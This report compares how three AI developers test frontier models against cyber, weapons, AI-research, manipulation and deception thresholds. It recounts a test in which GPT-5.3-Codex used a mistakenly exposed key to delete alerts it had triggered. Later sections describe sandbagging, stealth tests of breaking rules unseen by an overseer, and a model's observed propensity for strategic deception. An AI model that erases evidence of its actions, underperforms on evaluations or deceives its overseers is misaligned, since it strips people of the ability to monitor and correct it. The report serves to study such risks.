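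Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges, counting the scores Anthropic reported in five categories, including network challenges. It solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, 5 of the 15 medium ones and 3 of the 14 hard ones. It solved two network challenges, the easy one and one of the three medium ones. No earlier Claude model had solved a network challenge without special assistance. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on three larger networks of 25 to 50 machines, using software developed with Carnegie Mellon University that helped the model organise an attack. Opus 4 generally did better there than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic gave no scores.

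OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on two simulated networks. The larger imitated a small online shop, and the model had to get from one machine to the shop's sensitive data. The smaller had only two machines. ChatGPT agent could not finish either, even when OpenAI gave it a rough plan. In the shop network, it found the first servers but got stuck there. ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all solved both networks with high accuracy when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code.

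Google DeepMind drew its "key skills" set, which has 12 hard tasks, from a study of real attacks. The set covers researching a target, building tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. The company used it as a proxy for uplift, reasoning that even partly automating these skills would make sophisticated attacks cheaper.

### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

Each company counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once, so the number of attempts alone can change a score a great deal. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 46% chance of getting credit with 12 attempts, 79% with 30, and 92% with 50. Google DeepMind allowed Deep Think 50 attempts at the hard tasks in the key skills set but only 10 at the hard tasks in its main set, so even those two scores are not comparable.

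A score based on many attempts also means different things for different attackers. In a real network, failed attempts can alert the defenders. Anthropic noted that a novice who needs the model to work by itself may gain little from one that succeeds only after many tries, but an expert could benefit from a tool that explores and tests ideas on its own.

The three companies also label difficulty differently. Anthropic's medium tasks should take one person 1.5 to 4 hours. Google DeepMind defined medium as the level of a graduate student and hard as that of an experienced professional. OpenAI used an in-house expert's judgment to sort its tasks into high-school, collegiate and professional levels.

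The companies also changed their tests over time, so scores published at different times can't always be compared directly. OpenAI revised its set of challenges after releasing o3, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so it had to rerun o3 to compare it with a later model. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard tasks in the key skills set. Deep Think later solved 4, but Google DeepMind had made a few of the challenges harder in between, and Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

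A single public test, run on all the models under the same conditions, would avoid these problems. Cybench was an obvious candidate, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave a Cybench score for the models in the table. It also might not have been precise enough. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both solved 22 of the 39 tasks, although Sonnet 4 solved only 25 of the wider set of 58, six fewer than Opus 4.

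### How similar findings led to three statements

The companies' findings were broadly similar. Their models could solve many of the easier challenges but struggled with the tasks that most resembled a serious attack. Opus 4 got furthest on a simulated network, but the simulated networks differed too much to show that it was the strongest of the three models.

Anthropic concluded that its models did not demonstrate "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It did not say whether Opus 4 fitted its informal description of ASL-3, and its policy did not require it to. The lack of a verdict is therefore not evidence that Anthropic was less worried than the others.

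OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent to be below High in cybersecurity and found little difference between it and o3, which was also below High. In the same document, OpenAI argued that small improvements could add up to a High verdict in biology. It could have argued the same for cybersecurity, but the evidence against a High verdict was stronger there. OpenAI's models already scored above several groups of experts in biology, while the agent could not get through a two-machine network that OpenAI had deliberately made simple.

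Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. The company judged Deep Think to be below both CCLs because it struggled with the harder challenges. It responded to the alert with mitigations and more frequent testing.

OpenAI had no official mark just below High. If it had assessed Deep Think by its own process and agreed that the model fell short, it would have written only "below High". OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent and Google DeepMind's statement about Deep Think could therefore describe equally capable models.

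OpenAI soon began to give written warnings close to what Google DeepMind means by an alert. In November 2025, it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but still below High, and predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated both the verdict and the prediction for GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder challenges

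By the time Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had redefined its levels in terms of expected harm and dropped the requirement of a tenfold cost reduction. A model now reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company's report no longer assessed a separate level for automating attacks on weakly defended organisations.

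Google DeepMind still considered costs in its assessment. It had studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of the phase AI might automate. It used these estimates to help interpret the test results, but did not publish how large a saving would now reach the CCL.

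Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in the key skills set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 using shortcuts the designers had not intended, but Google DeepMind's experts gave it credit because they thought it could probably have solved both properly. The result put the model above the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind had expected this test to become too easy for its models and had worked with an outside partner to develop 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. The company wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the CCL.

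How much a score of zero rules out depends on the number of attempts. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, but did not say how many it made at the new ones. If a model fails a challenge 10 times, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 200 failures, that limit falls to about 1.5%. Because the model failed all 13 challenges, it is fairly safe to conclude that it could rarely complete such attacks alone.

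It is less clear that this rules out the CCL, which concerns help to human attackers. A criminal group could use the model for the stages it is good at and do the rest itself. Google DeepMind had made a similar point about Deep Think, writing that its main set of autonomous tasks could not rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1 because people might get significant help with phases the tasks did not cover. The new challenges covered more kinds of attack, and experts reviewed the results before the company reached its verdict. But the only score it published for them counts complete attacks, so a model that reliably completed four stages out of five would also have scored zero.

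Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses AI companies' documents, reproduces the cybersecurity verdict from Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The model was more capable in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but it still did not provide enough uplift to reach the CCL.

At least four Google models had now received the same verdict, although Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly twice as many hard tasks as its predecessors. "Alert threshold reached" therefore covers a wide range of ability. The first three alerts were also poor predictors, since each time the next model turned out to be below the CCL. Such false alarms may be acceptable, because they lead to some extra testing and precautions, whereas a missed warning could do far more harm.

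### OpenAI's first High verdict in cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose that level as a precaution, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain when he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only that post would think OpenAI had established that the model had the capability.

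OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched each skill to a test with a "canary threshold", a score at which it could no longer rule out High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

| Skill | Test | Result |
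|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Professional-level CTFs, 12 attempts each | GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications, average of three runs | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Complete attacks | 15 simulated networks, 16 attempts each | 12 solved, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex |

OpenAI did not publish the canary thresholds, but it said that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it lacked consistency. If OpenAI was referring to CVE-Bench, the threshold was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the challenges three times each, so the models differed by only about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The simulated networks are better evidence of an improvement, because GPT-5.3-Codex solved three that no earlier model in the comparison had solved.

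GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved both networks that ChatGPT agent had failed to solve in July 2025, yet OpenAI still judged the newer model to be below High in cybersecurity. ChatGPT agent was therefore probably well short of that threshold, though the same could not be said for biology.

OpenAI warned that doing well on all three tests was necessary for High but not sufficient. Its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice the attack and respond, and they lacked the clutter that makes the right path harder to find in a real network. They were not the "reasonably hardened" targets that the threshold describes. Like Anthropic's planning trial in biology, these tests could show that a model was below the threshold, but not that it had crossed it.

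OpenAI treated shortcuts more strictly than Google DeepMind had. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed the mistake and ran the scenario again, and the model failed. A real intruder might also delete the evidence, so the strict score may understate how dangerous the model was.

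An outside company, Irregular, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The model solved 86% of its network challenges, 72% of its vulnerability challenges and 53% of its evasion challenges. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different software, but Irregular's results alone would not have been a reason to treat only GPT-5.3-Codex as High. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks.

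### Whether the verdicts agree

In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its new model had reached High, while Google concluded that its own was below the CCL. In broad terms, the two thresholds had become more alike since mid-2025. OpenAI describes High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which is close to Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale". It is therefore hard to explain by wording alone why the verdicts differed.

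The verdicts differ partly because the companies treat mixed results differently. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both did well on narrower tasks, but each scored zero on a demanding test of multi-stage attacks. Google DeepMind took the zero as confirmation that its model was below the company's threshold. OpenAI reported its model's zero but still could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's threshold. The two tests were different, and GPT-5.3-Codex had also completed 12 simulated attacks on OpenAI's own networks, so it may have been the stronger model. The published results don't show whether OpenAI's process would have cleared Gemini 3 Pro.

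The verdicts differed more than their practical effects did. Google had been applying cyber mitigations since its models reached the alert threshold. OpenAI began to monitor conversations for high-risk activity, send some of that traffic to a weaker model, and ask frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Its framework requires safeguards at High, including protection against the model's own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. The framework does not require this last protection for a High verdict in biology.

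Anthropic's 2025 assessment cannot settle which company was right, because Anthropic had no formal threshold to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member company has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but its 2025 policy recognised the risk without defining the point at which a model becomes too dangerous.

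OpenAI rated later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It then announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the higher Critical level for Astra. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Google's new model as having "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. This is a product description and does not indicate whether the model reached the CCL.

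If Google found that one of its models had reached the cybersecurity CCL, the model's place on OpenAI's scale would still be uncertain. Google's April 2026 framework has only one critical level for cybersecurity, and the lower tracked levels it introduced do not cover cybersecurity. A model that had just reached OpenAI's High level and one that had reached Critical could both be above Google's threshold, and Google would publish the same verdict for both.

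## Risk domains that one developer rated and another did not

All three developers had thresholds for biological weapons and for AI research in mid-2025, but their lists of other domains differed. The table sorts each domain by what the developer did. A developer *rated* a domain if it compared its model with a written capability threshold. In other domains, it ran tests without a threshold, relied on outsiders whose results were unpublished, or reported no test.

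| Domain | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rated | Rated | Rated |
| Chemical weapons | Tested by others, results unpublished | Rated, using biological tests | Rated, using multiple-choice and outside tests |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tested by others, results unpublished | Tested without a threshold (refusals only) | Rated |
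| Cybersecurity | Tested without a threshold | Rated | Rated |
| AI research | Rated | Rated | Rated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Tested without a threshold (refusals only) | Studied without a threshold | Not tested |
| Deception and evasion of oversight | Tested without a threshold | No threshold; research planned | Rated |

"Refusals only" means the developer checked only whether the model declines harmful requests, which does not show what the model could do if it complied.

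### Chemical weapons

None of the three developers published results from an in-depth chemical test in mid-2025. Anthropic prioritized biology and left chemistry to the British and American government institutes, and it did not publish their chemical findings.

OpenAI uses biological tests to decide its chemical ratings as well. It gives priority to biology because a biological attack could do more harm, but it promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. Google DeepMind asked Deep Think both multiple-choice and open-ended questions about only one of the four weapon types, biology. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it left open-ended questions on chemistry to outside testers.

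Few of the past chemical plots that Gupta and colleagues counted caused mass casualties, which gives some support for putting biology first. But their study also shows the danger of using one weapon type to stand for another. The model in their study gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, so a company that tested it on biology alone might have cleared it. One study does not show how often this happens.

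OpenAI's use of biological evidence to rate chemical risk matters most when it rates a model below High. Treating ChatGPT agent as High for chemistry based on biological evidence was at worst overcautious. But OpenAI also relied on biological evidence when it rated o3 below High for chemistry, and that approach could have missed a model with unusual strength in chemistry.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

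The unpublished nuclear and radiological tests that Anthropic relied on come from a formal partnership it began with the US National Nuclear Security Administration in February 2024. To protect secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic sees only part of the evidence behind its verdict on these risks.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its rated categories and made them a "Research Category", an area it studies without setting a High or Critical threshold. It argued that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that materials such as fissile fuel are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons and tests whether they do. It prioritizes nuclear weapons, which it considers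 likely to do far more harm than radiological ones.

Google DeepMind tested both areas itself, but its short summary of Deep Think's open-ended answers did not separate biological, nuclear and radiological results. In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said that outside testers had rated the model's potential for nuclear and radiological misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and that the model's answers were not complete or actionable enough to give significant uplift.

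If OpenAI is right about classification, testers without access to classified information cannot determine how much a model would help with a nuclear weapon. They can still check whether it adds anything to what is on the web, which is what Google DeepMind reported. The American agency can test more than that, but outsiders then have to trust its conclusion, or Anthropic's account of it.

### What the "C", "R" and "N" were worth

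A model reaches a CBRN threshold if it gives enough help with any one of the four weapon types, so evidence about one type can justify a warning, but a developer needs evidence about all four to clear the model. If the developer is 95% sure that its model is safe for each type, and the four judgments are independent, it is only about 81% sure that the model is safe for all four (0.95⁴).

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and the evidence it published concerned biological weapons. That evidence does not suggest that the model was close to helping with a chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The classifiers that Anthropic initially activated also covered only biological weapons, which is consistent with this reading.

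Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, so that verdict depended more on the missing results than its verdict on Opus 4 did. Readers had to assume that the unpublished chemical, nuclear and radiological assessments contained no evidence against clearing the model. That assumption is reasonable, since Opus 4 was generally the stronger model and testers would probably have found any problem in it first, but outsiders cannot check it.

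People outside Google DeepMind cannot tell whether its August warning concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its November decision to clear Gemini 3 Pro was better supported, with published conclusions for all four types. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from their thresholds, and Google was the only one of the three that still had a formal threshold for them.

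### AI research

All three companies also rate a model's ability to do AI research. A model that speeds up this research could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. The table lists the mid-2025 thresholds, roughly from easiest to hardest to reach.

| Threshold | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
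| AI R&D-4 (Anthropic) | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Machine Learning R&D Uplift Level 1 (Google DeepMind) | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 |
| AI R&D-5 (Anthropic) | Fit two years of average progress into one |
| Machine Learning R&D Autonomy Level 1 (Google DeepMind) | Automate the whole of AI research and development at a competitive cost |
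| Critical (OpenAI) | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's High threshold is probably the easiest to reach, because an assistant can be very useful while a person still chooses the experiments and checks the results, whereas Anthropic's AI R&D-4 requires the model to do the whole job. The order is not certain, though, because OpenAI's standard is a mid-career engineer and Anthropic's is a beginning researcher. A model might replace the beginner without matching the engineer.

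The thresholds based on speed are easier to compare. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if growth on that scale takes only one year. That is twice the usual pace, which is close to Google DeepMind's example. OpenAI's equivalent is a five-fold acceleration. A model that tripled the speed of AI progress would therefore be past Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but might still be below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

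The tests behind the verdicts were quite different. Anthropic considers both of its thresholds ruled out if a model cannot do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 had mixed results on this easier standard. It succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts at removing near-duplicate entries from a file, above the required 20%, but solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard programming problems, when it needed to solve more than half.

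Anthropic therefore also relied on harder research tasks and a survey of its staff. In its best run, Opus 4 made one piece of code about 73 times faster, but it did not reach the threshold on the hardest version of the task. On a newer set of research tasks, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below AI R&D-4.

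Anthropic's system card calls AI R&D-4 "ASL-4 autonomy", but its policy requires only ASL-3 security for a model that reaches it. Anthropic must also make a written case that it has reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. That case is probably a more important safeguard than the security requirement, because Anthropic thinks the main danger at this level is sabotage by the model from inside the company, not theft of its weights.

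Google DeepMind tested Deep Think on five tasks from RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning problems that take a person several hours each. The model averaged 0.96, where 1 matches a human expert's solution, but the alert threshold was higher. The company concluded that the model had not reached the automation level and had "likely" not reached the acceleration level. It reasoned that a model so far from automating research was unlikely to speed up much of it.

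That inference is weaker than the first conclusion, because a model can speed up researchers without replacing any of them. OpenAI wrote its High threshold for this kind of model. Google DeepMind had no threshold that low, so the same model could be rated High at OpenAI and fall below every research threshold at Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind made the comparison harder in September 2025 by rewording two of its capability levels. A model previously reached the acceleration level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. It must now have "been used" that way, so on a strict reading a model reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened. The company also dropped doubling as an example of substantial acceleration. The automation level now concerns the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI. If "any" means a single team, this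 is much easier to reach than automating the whole process, but if it means every team, little has changed. Gemini 3 Pro did better on RE-Bench than the Gemini 2.5 models but remained well below the alert threshold.

Under its April 2026 framework, Google may also judge these levels by how much AI is speeding up its own research. Google reasons that its own experience should be a good guide to what the model can do, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such research. OpenAI's High likewise depends on how productive OpenAI's researchers are compared with 2024. Outsiders cannot measure how much faster a company's staff work, though they can rerun RE-Bench on a released model.

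### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a risk domain. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, saying that the risks of persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It continued to study how persuasive its models are, prohibit their use for political manipulation, and investigate influence operations.

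Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, resulting in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) cites a company representative as saying that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for the capability, some with human participants.

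Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a manipulation study with 610 people in the United Kingdom. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google DeepMind measured how much their opinions changed and whether they would then sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

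Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, although Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often. Google DeepMind reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds.

The study is good evidence that the chatbots could influence people but is less informative about severe harm. Signing a petition is a minor act, and a conversation with a chatbot differs from a flashcard in ways unrelated to manipulation, such as the chance to ask questions. Google DeepMind calls both the level and its assessment exploratory, and Google kept that description in April 2026.

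Anthropic had no persuasion threshold in 2025. In a footnote to its policy, it recognised the risk but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" for a commitment. Anthropic did test whether Claude refuses to help with influence operations. A model that refuses every such request could still be highly persuasive, so the result is not comparable with Google DeepMind's.

### Deception and evasion of oversight

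The companies also differed in how they treated models that might deceive their developers. Google DeepMind rated the *ability* to do so. A model reaches its first "instrumental reasoning" level when it has enough stealth and awareness of its own situation that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second level if the company still cannot rule this out when people or other systems monitor the model's reasoning.

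In one test of stealth, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, as long as an overseer does not catch it. In one test of awareness, the model has to notice that a setting limits the length of its answers and change it. Deep Think passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests, not counting a fifth stealth test that earlier models had passed. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had not reached either critical capability level.

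Anthropic looked more at what its models tend to do. The Claude Opus 4 system card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, with tests for deception, hidden goals, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). No capability threshold depended on the results. Anthropic's policy requires a formal case about misaligned goals only when a model reaches AI R&D-4.

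OpenAI placed sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its research categories. These two capabilities affect its decisions mainly through the rated categories. For example, if a model is High in cybersecurity and testers find that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. If a model sandbags, OpenAI must find a test that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

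Sandbagging could also undermine the ratings for weapons and cybersecurity. A model that sandbags on biology tests could score below OpenAI's High threshold even though its ability exceeds it. Comparing two companies' findings that their models fall below a threshold therefore assumes that neither model sandbagged, or that both companies would have noticed.

A model can tend to deceive and still fall below a capability threshold. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect users in rare cases but considered severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth. Another company could accept the same facts and still give the model a worrying alignment assessment.

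By then Google DeepMind had made its misalignment levels exploratory and stopped tying them to explicit criteria for acceptable risk. In April 2026, Google turned the first level, which had counted as critical in mid-2025, into a tracked capability level with almost the same wording. A model that reaches it now needs periodic assessments of the risk from misalignment, including when Google's own staff use it.

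### Why a developer leaves a domain out

OpenAI has published the most systematic explanation. It rates a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm;
- net new: the same attacker could not have done it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021;
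- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measures could prevent it from following.

Failing any one of the five criteria is enough to exclude a capability. OpenAI excluded persuasion mainly because of its definition of severe harm, so that exclusion rests on a judgment about how bad the outcome would be. Its reason for excluding nuclear weapons is very different. It did not name the criterion they fail, but its argument about classified information concerns what it is able to test, which fits "measurable" best. OpenAI writes that the capabilities in its research categories still have "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm".

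OpenAI's fifth criterion, which excludes harm that is slow and reversible, may also help explain the disagreement over manipulation. Google acknowledges that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other kinds and that society could defend against it. It takes this as a reason to avoid very costly security, but still rates the domain.

Anthropic left out chemical tests and persuasion mostly because of its priorities and how much was known. It had only an ongoing assessment for cyber operations because the right threshold and safeguards were unclear. Anthropic based these choices on commissioned research, forecasts and discussions with experts, and it expected to add thresholds later. Google DeepMind describes research on severe manipulation as "nascent", which may be why it had no critical capability level for it before September 2025.

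An omission can therefore be weak evidence that a developer considers a domain less urgent, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe there, because the developer may have had no test that could show it was unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use when Google DeepMind had no manipulation level, and the later study found that it changed people's minds more effectively than flashcards. The model turned out to be below the alert threshold, which nobody could have inferred from the missing rating.
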